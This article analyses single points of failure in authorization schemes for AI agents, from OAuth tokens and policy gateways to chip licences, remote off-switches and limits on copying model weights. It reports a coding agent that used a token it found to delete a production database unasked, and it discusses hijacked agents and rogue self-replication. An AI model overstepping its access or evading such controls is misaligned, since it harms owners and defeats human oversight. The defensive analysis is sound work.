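# Single points of failure in centralized authorization for AI agents

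## What it means for an AI agent to need permission from an authority

In centralized authorization, one party decides what a piece of software may do, and other systems refuse the software's requests unless that party has agreed. Companies have long managed staff logins this way and now do the same for AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, defines an agent as an AI system that acts toward a goal based on decisions its model makes as it runs. By this definition, a program that reads a supplier's invoice, checks it and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a letter to the supplier is not.

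The authority, or issuer, is the party whose signature or answer the agent needs. The verifier is the service, device or chip that checks for permission before letting the agent proceed. Permission is usually a credential, a signed data record stating who an agent is or what it may do. A short-lived credential is called a token. A signed approval permits one particular action. A licence permits an agent to run for a stated time or amount of computation, and a chip could enforce it. Many current schemes use OAuth, a web standard for delegating access.

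### Why an owner or a regulator would make an agent ask

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token covered the user's whole account, so Railway's software accepted it, as it would have for any routine script, and ran the deletion at once. Railway later recovered the data and made such deletions reversible for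 48 hours.

Requiring a person to approve every deletion would probably have prevented this, but only if Railway's systems had enforced the rule. An instruction to the agent is weaker protection, because the agent had already strayed from its task. This is the basic case for putting the check outside the agent.

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects of firms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. A month earlier, a global financial watchdog had urged firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls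 for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Every service could keep its own rules, so none of this requires a single authority. South recommends instead that services hand the decision to a dedicated authorization server, so that administrators can set policy in one place and users face fewer prompts. This is sensible advice, but it also concentrates the risk in that server.

The example here is an invented payments company that runs 10,000 agents to settle invoices. Each agent needs a one-hour token from a single issuer, and any payment above $10,000 needs a separate signed approval. In the starting design, the same authority signs both the tokens and the approvals with one key.

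### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that only someone with the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The signer's software condenses the message into a short number, called the digest, then combines the digest with the private key to make the signature. The verifier computes the digest of the message it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest.

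A small example shows how RSA, one of the methods that the standard approves, works. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the digest of a message is 2. The signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The verifier raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the message so that its digest became 5, the remainder would not match it. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are impractical to factor.

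The authority signs permissions with its private key. Anyone who can use that key can issue valid permissions, and no one can tell from the signature whether the authority or a thief made it.

A public key is only a number, so the verifier also has to know whose it is. A certificate is a record that binds a public key to a named holder, signed by a certificate authority (CA) that vouches for the link. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes how software starts with only a few trusted CA keys and reaches the rest through chains. For example, a browser might hold the key of one CA, which has signed a certificate for a second CA, which has signed a website's certificate. The browser checks each signature until it reaches a key it already holds. Someone who steals a key near the top of the chain can therefore vouch for anything below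 it.

Anyone can check a certificate, so it can safely pass through untrusted machines. The same is true of a token. The payments company can let an agent carry its own token because the agent cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

Proving identity and granting permission are separate tasks. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) compares an identity certificate to a passport and a permission to an entry visa, which usually comes from a different authority and expires sooner. It advises against putting permissions in the identity certificate, because permissions change more often than identities, so the certificate would need replacing more often, and because its issuer usually has no authority over what the holder may do. At the payments company, a certificate proves that a request comes from agent 4127, and the token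 records that the agent may pay suppliers until ten o'clock.

Every credential of this kind carries an expiry date. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority (CA), issues website certificates that last 90 days by default, with six-day certificates as an option, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Industry rules will cap lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029. Sometimes a credential has to be cancelled before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the holder's private key. This is called revocation. Traditionally, the CA publishes a signed list of cancelled certificates at intervals. Cooper points out that a verifier may not learn of a cancellation until the next list appears, which can take an hour, a day or a week depending on the CA. Verifiers can instead ask an online service about each certificate, which is quicker, but they then have to trust the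 service and need it to be running.

Very short lifetimes avoid much of the problem. Farrell and colleagues note that permissions lasting only hours can do without revocation. If someone steals a one-hour token at the payments company, it stops working within the hour. But the company then depends on its issuer for a new token every hour for every agent.

### One payment from request to settlement

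At 9:00 agent 4127 asks the issuer for a token. It signs the request with its own private key and attaches its certificate. The issuer checks the certificate, looks up whether agent 4127 is still in service and what its duties are, and signs a token. The token names the agent and its public key, allows payments to suppliers of up to $10,000 each, and expires at 10:00.

At 9:20 the agent has a $4,000 invoice to settle. It sends the payment order and the token to the payment service, which is the verifier. The service uses the issuer's public key, which it already holds, to check the issuer's signature on the token. It also checks the time, the amount, and the agent's own signature on the order. Many tokens in use today are bearer tokens, which don't require that last check. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that anyone who gets hold of a bearer token can present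 it. Here all the checks succeed, and the service sends the money without involving the issuer.

At 9:40 an invoice for $18,500 arrives, and the agent's token alone is no longer enough. The agent sends the details to the authority, where a person or an automated rule reviews them. If the request passes, the authority signs an approval that names the payee, the amount and the invoice number. The payment service checks that the approval matches the payment order and marks it as used, so it can't be used again. At 10:00 the token expires and agent 4127 has to ask the authority for a new one.

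In this design the agent fetches the token and presents it, which Farrell and colleagues call "push". Under "pull", the payment service would fetch the agent's permissions from the issuer or from a directory. If the service checked every payment with the issuer, the company could withdraw a permission almost instantly, but even a one-minute outage at the issuer would stop all payments.

With either arrangement the payment service tests signatures, dates and amounts. It cannot test whether the authority had good reason to sign.

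### Four ways an authority can fail

*Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines a single point of failure as any component, vendor or service whose compromise or disruption could disrupt critical operations. Its example is Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. In February 2024, attackers entered its systems through a remote access server that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack disrupted claims processing across the country, hospitals reported losing more than $1 million a day, and the health information of over 100 million people was compromised.

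For an authorization scheme, the definition of a single point of failure has to be slightly wider. It is a component whose failure alone defeats the scheme, either by blocking actions that the rules permit or by allowing actions that they forbid. In the second case, the system may appear to work normally while it sends payments to the wrong people.

An authority can become a single point of failure in four ways. The most obvious is that an attacker copies its signing key, or breaks into its systems and makes them sign. A thief with the payments company's key could write a token for any of the 10,000 agents and put the thief's own public key in it, which defeats the check on the agent's signature. The thief could also forge approvals for large payments, because the same key signs both. Something similar happened in 2011, when a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, led to fraudulent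 certificates that somebody used against Gmail users in Iran.

A failed server or a bad software update can also leave an authority unable to answer. Payments above $10,000 would stop at once, since each needs a fresh approval. Smaller payments would stop gradually as the agents' tokens expired. If the agents renew at evenly spread times, half would have no valid token after 30 minutes and none would have one after an hour.

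An insider may misuse the authority. For example, an employee who reviews large payments might approve one to a company that a relative owns. Defences that keep outsiders away from the key don't prevent this, because obtaining signatures is part of the employee's job.

The remaining failure is capture, in which the authority's decisions come under the control of a party it was not set up to serve, such as an owner, a government, or a firm it licenses. The payments company's owner might order the issuer to refuse tokens to any agent that pays a rival's suppliers. Unlike in insider misuse, the orders can come through the proper channels, so the staff who carry them out may be following procedure correctly.

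People notice an outage within minutes. The other failures can last much longer because every signature is valid, so to notice them someone has to compare what the authority signed with what it should have signed.

### Why agents raise the stakes

Certificate authorities and login servers had these weaknesses long before AI agents existed. With agents, more depends on one issuer and the damage mounts faster. The payments company's signing key covers 10,000 agents, while a leaked employee password exposes only one employee's access. South describes an agent as having a human's delegated authority and a machine's speed, and adds that agents can pass their authority on to sub-agents, so one compromised identity can cause harm down a whole chain of agents.

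Token expiry offers less protection when an agent acts quickly. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that can make one payment per second. A one-hour token would allow 3,600 payments, and if each were just under the $10,000 limit, the attacker could take almost $36 million without a signed approval. South suggests limiting credentials by the number of operations instead of relying on time alone. A token good for 50 payments would cap the loss at $500,000, whatever the agent's speed.

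People can't review everything either. If each of the 10,000 agents asked for ten approvals a day and each took a reviewer 30 seconds, the company would need more than 100 people reviewing requests for eight hours a day. Those reviewers would probably stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

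The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. But the test setting alone can hardly explain a drop from 17% to 5%. The drop is a good reason for the payments company to reserve signed approvals for the few payments above $10,000, where a reviewer might still read each one. The alternative is an automated reviewer. Anthropic's blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the people did, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. But if every agent's requests go through the same automated reviewer, a dangerous command that it misses for one agent will probably get through for the others too.

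## Describing the scheme: credentials and approvals for single actions

Finding the weak points of an authorization scheme requires a list of who signs what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the moment when an agent calls a tool, such as a database or a payment service. Up to four parties are involved in that call: the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. A valid credential does not show that the user wanted the action or had the right to ask for it.

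For each design below, the list should record who can permit, refuse or revoke an action, how long a permission lasts, and whether the authority must be online whenever the agent acts. A company may use several designs at once. The payments company, for example, uses both hourly tokens and signed approvals for large payments.

### Access tokens from an identity provider

Under OAuth, the authority is usually an identity provider, the server that handles a company's logins. Suppose an accountant at the payments company wants an agent to read invoices in the company's document store. The agent's software sends the accountant's browser to the identity provider with a list of requested permissions. The accountant logs in and approves them, and the provider returns a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to each request. The document store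 checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions before it returns an invoice.

South reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, requires an extra step to protect against theft of the code. The agent's software generates a random secret and sends a digest of it with the first request. The software must then reveal the secret to exchange the code, and a thief who has intercepted only the code doesn't know the secret.

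The accountant can refuse by not agreeing, the identity provider by not issuing a token, and the document store by rejecting a request. Once the agent has its token, it can keep working while the provider is offline. But a cancellation takes effect only when the token expires, unless the store checks every token with the provider.

Shorter tokens reduce that delay. Switching 10,000 agents from one-hour to five-minute tokens raises demand from about three new tokens a second to about 33, which is still a light load for a server. But with five-minute tokens, a five-minute outage at the identity provider would leave every agent idle.

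A related standard lets an agent ask for approval of a single action long after the user has logged off. As South describes it, the agent sends the identity provider a short description of the action, the provider notifies the user's phone, and the agent does other work until the user answers. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object that this method can't keep pace with autonomous agents. That seems right for routine requests, which would overwhelm the payments company's reviewers, but the method would still suit the few payments above $10,000.

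Many organizations don't yet give each agent its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key works like a fixed password for software. If 50 agents share one, the organization can't cancel it for one without cutting off the other 49.

### A policy service that decides and a gateway that enforces

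An access token fixes an agent's permissions in advance. A company can instead decide on each request as it arrives. The agent sends its requests through a gateway, called the policy enforcement point. The gateway passes the details to a separate service, the policy decision point, which compares them with the company's rules and returns "permit" or "deny". For a $4,000 payment, the details might be the agent's ID number, the employee it works for, the payee and the amount. The gateway then forwards or blocks the payment request and logs the result.

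Each permission covers one request, so a change to the rules takes effect on the next request. The decision service must be online for every request, and an outage stops all work unless the gateway has a fallback. The gateway needs as much protection as the decision service, because whoever controls it can forward payments without approval. According to South, the OpenID Foundation is standardizing the messages between the gateway and the decision service, which should let a company buy them from different vendors.

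A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its delete command straight to Railway with a token it had found, so the command might have bypassed a gateway at PocketOS. To prevent this, the service behind the gateway has to reject any request that doesn't come through the gateway.

The rules also have to account for the person the agent is acting for. Suppose a clerk may approve payments only up to $1,000, but an agent may pay up to $10,000. If the decision service checks only the agent's identity, the clerk can get around the limit by asking the agent to make a $9,000 payment. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester lacks.

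### A vault that keeps credentials from the agent

The PocketOS agent could use a powerful token because it could read the file that held the token. A vault keeps the credential from the agent and makes the request on its behalf. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such designs. In one, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credential then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. South describes a similar design for older services, in which a gateway inspects the agent's token and swaps it for the plain API key the service expects.

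The key in the vault may be valid for years, but an agent can use it only for requests the vault approves, so the vault's operator can cut an agent off at its next request. However, the vault has to be online for every action. The outside service may receive the same key for every agent, in which case only the vault's records show which agent made each request. A break-in at the vault could expose the credentials for every service the agents use.

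### Approvals for one exact transaction

A signed approval is safest when nobody can reuse it or change what it covers. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment scheme for their company, ChainIT, that is designed to prevent both. The agent may propose a payment but can't reach the account credentials. ChainIT's software computes a digest of the details, including the payer, payee, amount and currency, and checks the proposal against the customer's rules. If the rules require human approval, a person approves the digest. The software then issues a credential that works once, only for the payment with that digest. If someone changes the payee's account number after the approval, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

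The software also reserves part of the agent's budget before it issues the credential. Suppose an agent has $20,000 left for the day and submits two $15,000 payments at the same time. Without a reservation, both checks could read the $20,000 balance before either payment goes through, and the agent would spend $30,000. Reserving $15,000 for one payment leaves $5,000, so the check on the other fails.

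For low-risk payments, the design can accept a recent stored record showing that the agent is still authorized, but high-risk payments need a live check. The payments company could use the same $10,000 threshold to separate the two.

### Passing narrower rights to sub-agents

Agent 4127 might hand part of its work, such as paying one supplier, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs only part of 4127's permissions, perhaps to pay that supplier up to $2,000 until 9:30. According to Otsuka and colleagues, each handover must narrow the permissions.

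Cryptography can enforce that rule without the authority's help. Zhou and Zhang mention a system that uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further. The issuer runs the original permission and a secret key through a one-way function to produce a tag. To add a limit, agent 4127 runs the old tag and the new limit through the function, then passes on the new tag in place of the old one. The sub-agent can add limits the same way but can't remove one, because it can't recover the old tag from the new one.

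A verifier that holds the secret key checks a tag by recalculating it and comparing the two. With that key, the verifier could also create permissions, and so could an attacker who broke into it. Ordinary digital signatures avoid this problem because the verifier holds only a public key.

In some systems a language model chooses how much permission to delegate. Zhou and Zhang point out that cryptography can stop later agents from widening that permission, but it doesn't correct a permission that was too broad at the start.

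Each agent in a chain acts as a small issuer of credentials. The authority may have no record of a sub-agent, so it can't refuse that sub-agent individually, and the sub-agent may keep working after its parent has stopped. VERA, another system in the survey, handles revocation by recording delegations as a network of links. If agents 4127 and 5310 use the same sub-agent to check invoices, cancelling 4127's link leaves 5310's in force.

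OAuth handles a single delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying longer chains. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes that OAuth tokens also record the task, its limits, the chain of delegation and any need for human oversight. The draft is a work in progress and was due to expire in August 2026.

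### Signed payment mandates

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), permission starts with the shopper. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows a merchant that the agent may buy certain goods. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the firm that releases the shopper's payment details, that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a digest of the order that the merchant signed, so neither works for a different order.

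When the user is present, the agent assembles the order and sends it to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary fixed code, not a language model. The user checks the order there and signs. The agent then takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, receives a payment credential, and gives that credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant.

A user who will be away signs an open mandate in advance, setting limits on what the agent may do. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent may buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from a named merchant within an hour. The open mandate includes the agent's public key. Once the agent has found the shoes, it signs the finished order with its private key and presents it with the open mandate. The merchant and the credential provider check the order against the limits, and must refuse it if there is even one limit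 their software doesn't recognize.

These firms still have to rely on someone else to confirm that the user agreed. An outside issuer can give the user a credential that works with many agents. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign mandates with its own key after the user agrees in the company's interface. This is simpler, but anyone who can use the company's key can sign for any of its users. AP2 requires the company to deny the agent access to the key.

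The AP2 specification has no procedure for cancelling a mandate. Instead, it recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. It also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which is meant to stop it from buying the same item twice. But this rule works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

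### SAGA's central Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that controls which agents may contact each other. One service, the Provider, handles registration and introductions. A user registers with the Provider, which confirms through an outside identity service that the user is human. The user then registers each agent, signs its details, and uploads a contact policy and a batch of one-time keys. A policy might let any email agent at one company collect ten keys.

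To contact agent A, agent B sends a request to the Provider, which checks A's policy and issues one key. B presents the key to A, and A gives B a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. B attaches the token to its later messages, which go straight to A. When the token runs out, B has to go back to the Provider.

Under these limits, ten keys and ten requests per token would let a hijacked agent make at most 100 requests to agent A before A's owner raised the limit. Allowing more requests per token reduces trips to the Provider but gives a hijacked agent longer to do damage. The trips take little time. With ten requests per token, agents in Asia and Europe, and the Provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to an expense-report task that otherwise took about 28 seconds.

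A's owner can block B by changing the policy, or deactivate A, but can't deactivate anyone else's agent. Blocking B stops the Provider from giving B new keys. A token that B already holds may keep working until it reaches its limits, unless A discards it.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks by malicious agents. It stopped seven outright. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token but could use it only up to its limits. All the tests assumed an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had helped design SAGA, dropped that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They found that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking who they were, ignore an owner's order to deactivate an agent, or give out extra keys.

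SAGA's security also depends on whether the certificate authority (CA) is separate from the Provider. In the written protocol, an outside CA issues users' certificates, so a dishonest Provider would need the CA's help to pose as a user. In the version that Syros and colleagues built, the CA is inside the Provider. Anyone who took over that Provider could probably create a certificate in any user's name and sign as that user, which makes the Provider the sole root of trust.

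### The designs side by side

| Design | Who permits | Who can refuse | Who can revoke, and how fast | How long a permission lasts | Must the authority be online for every action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | Identity provider, often with a user's consent | User, identity provider, service | Identity provider; at expiry, or at once if the service asks about each token | Usually minutes or hours | No, only to issue and renew tokens |
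| Policy service and gateway | Policy service | Policy service, gateway, service behind it | Whoever sets the rules; from the next request | One request | Yes |
| Credential vault | Vault, sometimes with a user's approval | Vault, outside service | Vault's operator; from the next request | One request or one session | Yes |
| Single-transaction approval | Authority, with a person for some payments | Authority, approver, payment software | Authority; until the payment goes through | One transaction | Yes, to issue each approval |
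| Delegation to sub-agents | Authority for the first agent, then each agent for the next | Any agent in the chain, service | Varies; often only at expiry | No longer than the parent's permission | No |
| Payment mandate | User, or agent's provider after the user agrees | User, merchant, credential provider, payment processor | No set procedure; lapses at expiry | One purchase, within the expiry time | Not the mandate's signer if the user signed limits in advance, but the credential provider must respond |
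| SAGA | Provider gives a key, then the receiving agent issues a token | Provider, receiving agent | Receiving agent's owner; Provider stops new keys at once | Until the token's time or request limit | No, only for each new token |

The designs that revoke fastest need the authority online for every action. A designer therefore has to choose, for each kind of action, whether fast revocation matters more than being able to act while the authority is offline. The payments company might accept an hour's delay in cutting off an agent that pays small invoices, but not in cutting off one that can move $1 million.

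### The case for centralizing

Suppose the payments company has 40 internal services and each keeps its own rules for agents. Lowering the payment limit from $10,000 to $5,000 then takes 40 changes, instead of the one needed with a single policy service, and any service that someone forgets to update will still allow payments of up to $10,000.

Shutting down a compromised agent is easier too. South says the company should delete the agent's identity and pass that deletion on to every connected system, because cancelling its current credentials isn't enough. SCIM, a standard that companies already use to remove departing employees' accounts, could transmit the deletion, and work to extend it to agents is under way. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the organizations that asked for unique credentials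 for agents and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in these requests. A central deletion also takes effect only when the connected services act on it, and some may wait for the agent's token to expire.

A central gateway can also keep a single audit log, so an investigator can search one log instead of 40. South notes that services today often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. If the token names both the user and the agent, the gateway can record who authorized a payment and which agent made it. The log will still miss any request that bypassed the gateway.

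These are good reasons for a company to centralize authorization for its own agents and services. They are weaker between companies, because the payments company can't make its bank follow its policy service's decisions. South finds that OAuth works well when one organization controls both the agents and the tools, and less well when agents work across organizations or act for several people at once. One proposed alternative is an identity that the agent controls with its own keys, without a central issuer.

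### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation advised companies to build on OAuth and SCIM instead of inventing their own methods. It warned that if each vendor created its own identity system for agents, developers would have to connect to each one separately and deal with different weaknesses in each.

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The candidates included OAuth, MCP and SCIM. The project would start with agents inside organizations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues asked how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. They planned to apply NIST's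 draft guidance on protecting tokens from forgery and theft, but they did not directly ask what should happen if the issuer itself failed.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. One response came from SpruceID, which wanted authorization policies to be signed documents that different systems could verify independently. A service could then detect whether someone had altered a policy on its way from the authority.

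NIST's post on agent identity, which drew on the comments, describes people lending agents their own passwords and developers leaving long-lived keys in configuration files. Its remedies include an OAuth extension that lets an agent request a detailed permission, such as permission to make one payment to one supplier rather than payments in general.

The NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the project, now mostly uses the term "SI agents" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has released a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. In November 2026 the demonstration was still being planned, so companies building a scheme can't yet copy a working example from NIST.

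## Describing the scheme: licences to run and to make copies

An agent with an expired token can still run, so it can go on planning and writing code, and like the PocketOS agent it may come across another token that works. A licence to run controls the computation itself, because the chip that runs the agent's model stops computing without a valid one. In most of these proposals, the authority is a regulator and the verifier is the chip.

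This control is less precise than a token because the licence covers a chip, not an agent. Suppose the payments company runs its 10,000 agents on 200 AI chips, 50 to a chip. If the regulator withholds one chip's licence to stop one bad agent, the other 49 stop too. If the company's software automatically moves work from failed chips to working ones, the bad agent will soon be running again.

### Petrie's offline licences

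Petrie (2024) gives a detailed design for such a licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Its main purpose is to enforce US export controls on AI chips. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working, because the regulator would not renew its licence. Petrie kept the design simple so that manufacturers could update the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) to add it to chips they have already sold.

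A licence is a small file that holds the ID of one chip, the licence's own ID number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about 6.6 days at 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip.

When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its memory for a licence and tests it. The chip ID in the licence must match its own. The licence number must be higher than any it has used before, so a chip that has used licence 11 will accept licence 12 but never licence 11 again. The allowance must be reasonable, which rules out negative numbers. The signature must be valid under the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains. If the chip finds no licence that passes, it requests one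 and does no work until a valid licence arrives.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for the next licence.

The scheme is offline in the sense that the regulator needn't be reachable while the chip runs. The regulator can issue licences in advance, and an owner whose chips have no internet connection could apply by email. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, partly because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. But manufacturers could deliver the regulator's signed licences from servers they already run. Licences would then stop arriving if either the regulator or the manufacturer failed.

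The regulator can't cancel a licence it has issued. It can only decline to send the next one, so the size of the allowance determines how long a shutdown takes. If an owner has four unused licences of 10^15 cycles, the chip can run for another 26 days. That is useful if the regulator's servers fail, but it also gives a smuggler 26 days of computing. Unused licences don't expire, because they limit cycles rather than time. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator could require a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences.

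The chip's memory limits how short the licences can be. The chip could record used licences in fuses that it can blow but never restore, so that an owner can't erase the record. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, licences of 10^15 cycles would run the chip for less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and the regulator might then need 18 days to stop the chip. Switching the chip off uses up licences faster, because the chip loses whatever remained of the current one.

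A chip with no secure memory could instead ask for permission each time it starts. It would put a new random number in its request, and the regulator would sign the request and send it back. The owner couldn't reuse an old reply, because it wouldn't contain the new number. But this version barely works offline, since every restart depends on the regulator. After a power cut at a data centre with 20,000 chips, the regulator would receive 20,000 requests at once, and no chip could work until it had a reply.

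Owners might also tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism, though Petrie expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

### The regulator's key and the manufacturer's key

Every chip in Petrie's scheme depends on two private keys. The regulator signs licences with one, so anyone who obtains that key can license any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce this risk. The manufacturer signs firmware with the other. A thief who obtained that key could sign firmware that skips the licence check or replaces the regulator's public key with the thief's own. An employee of the manufacturer could achieve the same result by putting a backdoor in the official firmware.

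The regulator could therefore guard its own key perfectly and still lose control of the scheme, because the chips' manufacturer holds the firmware key. If the regulator's own key were stolen, the manufacturer would also have to put a new public key into new firmware, and the chips' owners would have to install it. Honest owners would probably do so, but a smuggler could keep the old firmware and use forged licences indefinitely. Petrie raises the same problem with firmware that has a security flaw. A chip can refuse to go back to an older version, but only after its owner has installed the newer one.

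### The crypto drip

A regulator could stop chips much faster if the chips needed a constant supply of permissions to keep running. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this a "crypto drip" and credits the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote about it in 2022. The regulator would issue cryptographic tokens to a project it had approved as safe, and the project would share them out among its chips. If the tokens expire soon after issue, the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by halting the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the way scientists breed dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape from the laboratory die.

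If each token lasted one minute, the regulator could stop the payments company's chips within a minute instead of a week. An outage at the issuer would stop them just as quickly, as with short-lived access tokens. A fault in the company's own system for passing tokens to its chips would do the same, even if the regulator's system was working normally. The chips would also need a clock that their owner can't set back. Petrie's design doesn't need one because it counts cycles.

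The crypto drip is only an idea. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it in a few sentences in a list of research challenges, and don't specify what a token contains or how long it should last. The same list includes a version that needs no supply of tokens, in which the hardware would refuse to run a program after its built-in expiry date. This would prevent an outage from stopping the program early, but it would also prevent any authority from doing so.

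### Licences for training runs and a remote off-switch

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor could inspect what goes in and out of the chip and block work that breaks a set of rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys. Because the guarantee processor can examine the work, a licence could cover certain kinds of computation instead of everything the chip does.

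For example, the rules might require a licence only for very large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A developer would get a licence by passing an audit, and the authority could end the licence by refusing to renew it. If the authority went offline, this training would stop when the licences expired, but agents using finished models, such as those at the payments company, would keep running.

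The authority could also approve training runs one at a time. This resembles the signed approval for the $18,500 invoice, but a training run is harder to specify than a payment, which has an exact payee and amount. The approval would have to describe the run well enough for the guarantee processor to identify it.

The broadest rule would require a current licence for any use of the chip. Petrie and colleagues describe this as effectively a remote off-switch. They conclude that an off-switch is reliable only if it works by withholding permission, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. The drawback for the authority is that the chip can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a broken server. In both cases no new licence arrives and the chip stops, unless its rules let some basic work continue.

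Even a flexHEG chip that needs no licence might depend on an authority. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months or so, and block the chip if its owner doesn't install one. This would help against the smuggler who keeps old firmware after a key theft, because the old firmware would stop working within three months. But whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by failing to produce one. A list of the scheme's authorities should therefore include the party that signs updates, even if it never issues a licence.

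The same party could also change the rules for everyone, which is why the proposal allows for updates that need signatures from several states. The scheme is not close to deployment. The enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect physical security and verification methods to take several years to develop.

### Permission to make copies

A chip licence like Petrie's doesn't limit how many agents run on the chip. If an agent starts one copy of itself every hour, and each copy does the same, there will be 1,024 agents after ten hours.

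To run on a new machine, a copy needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. FlexHEG chips could control access to the weights through what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. Before the weights leave the chip, the guarantee processor encrypts them with the public key of an approved device, so only that device can decrypt them. This is meant to let less trusted customers use a powerful model without being able to steal it or remove its safeguards. It should also stop an agent from copying itself to an unapproved machine, because that machine couldn't decrypt the weights. However, an approved device could still run many copies unless the rules set a limit.

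Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want physical security rules to prevent "rogue system self-replication", but they don't explain how an authority would approve a legitimate copy.

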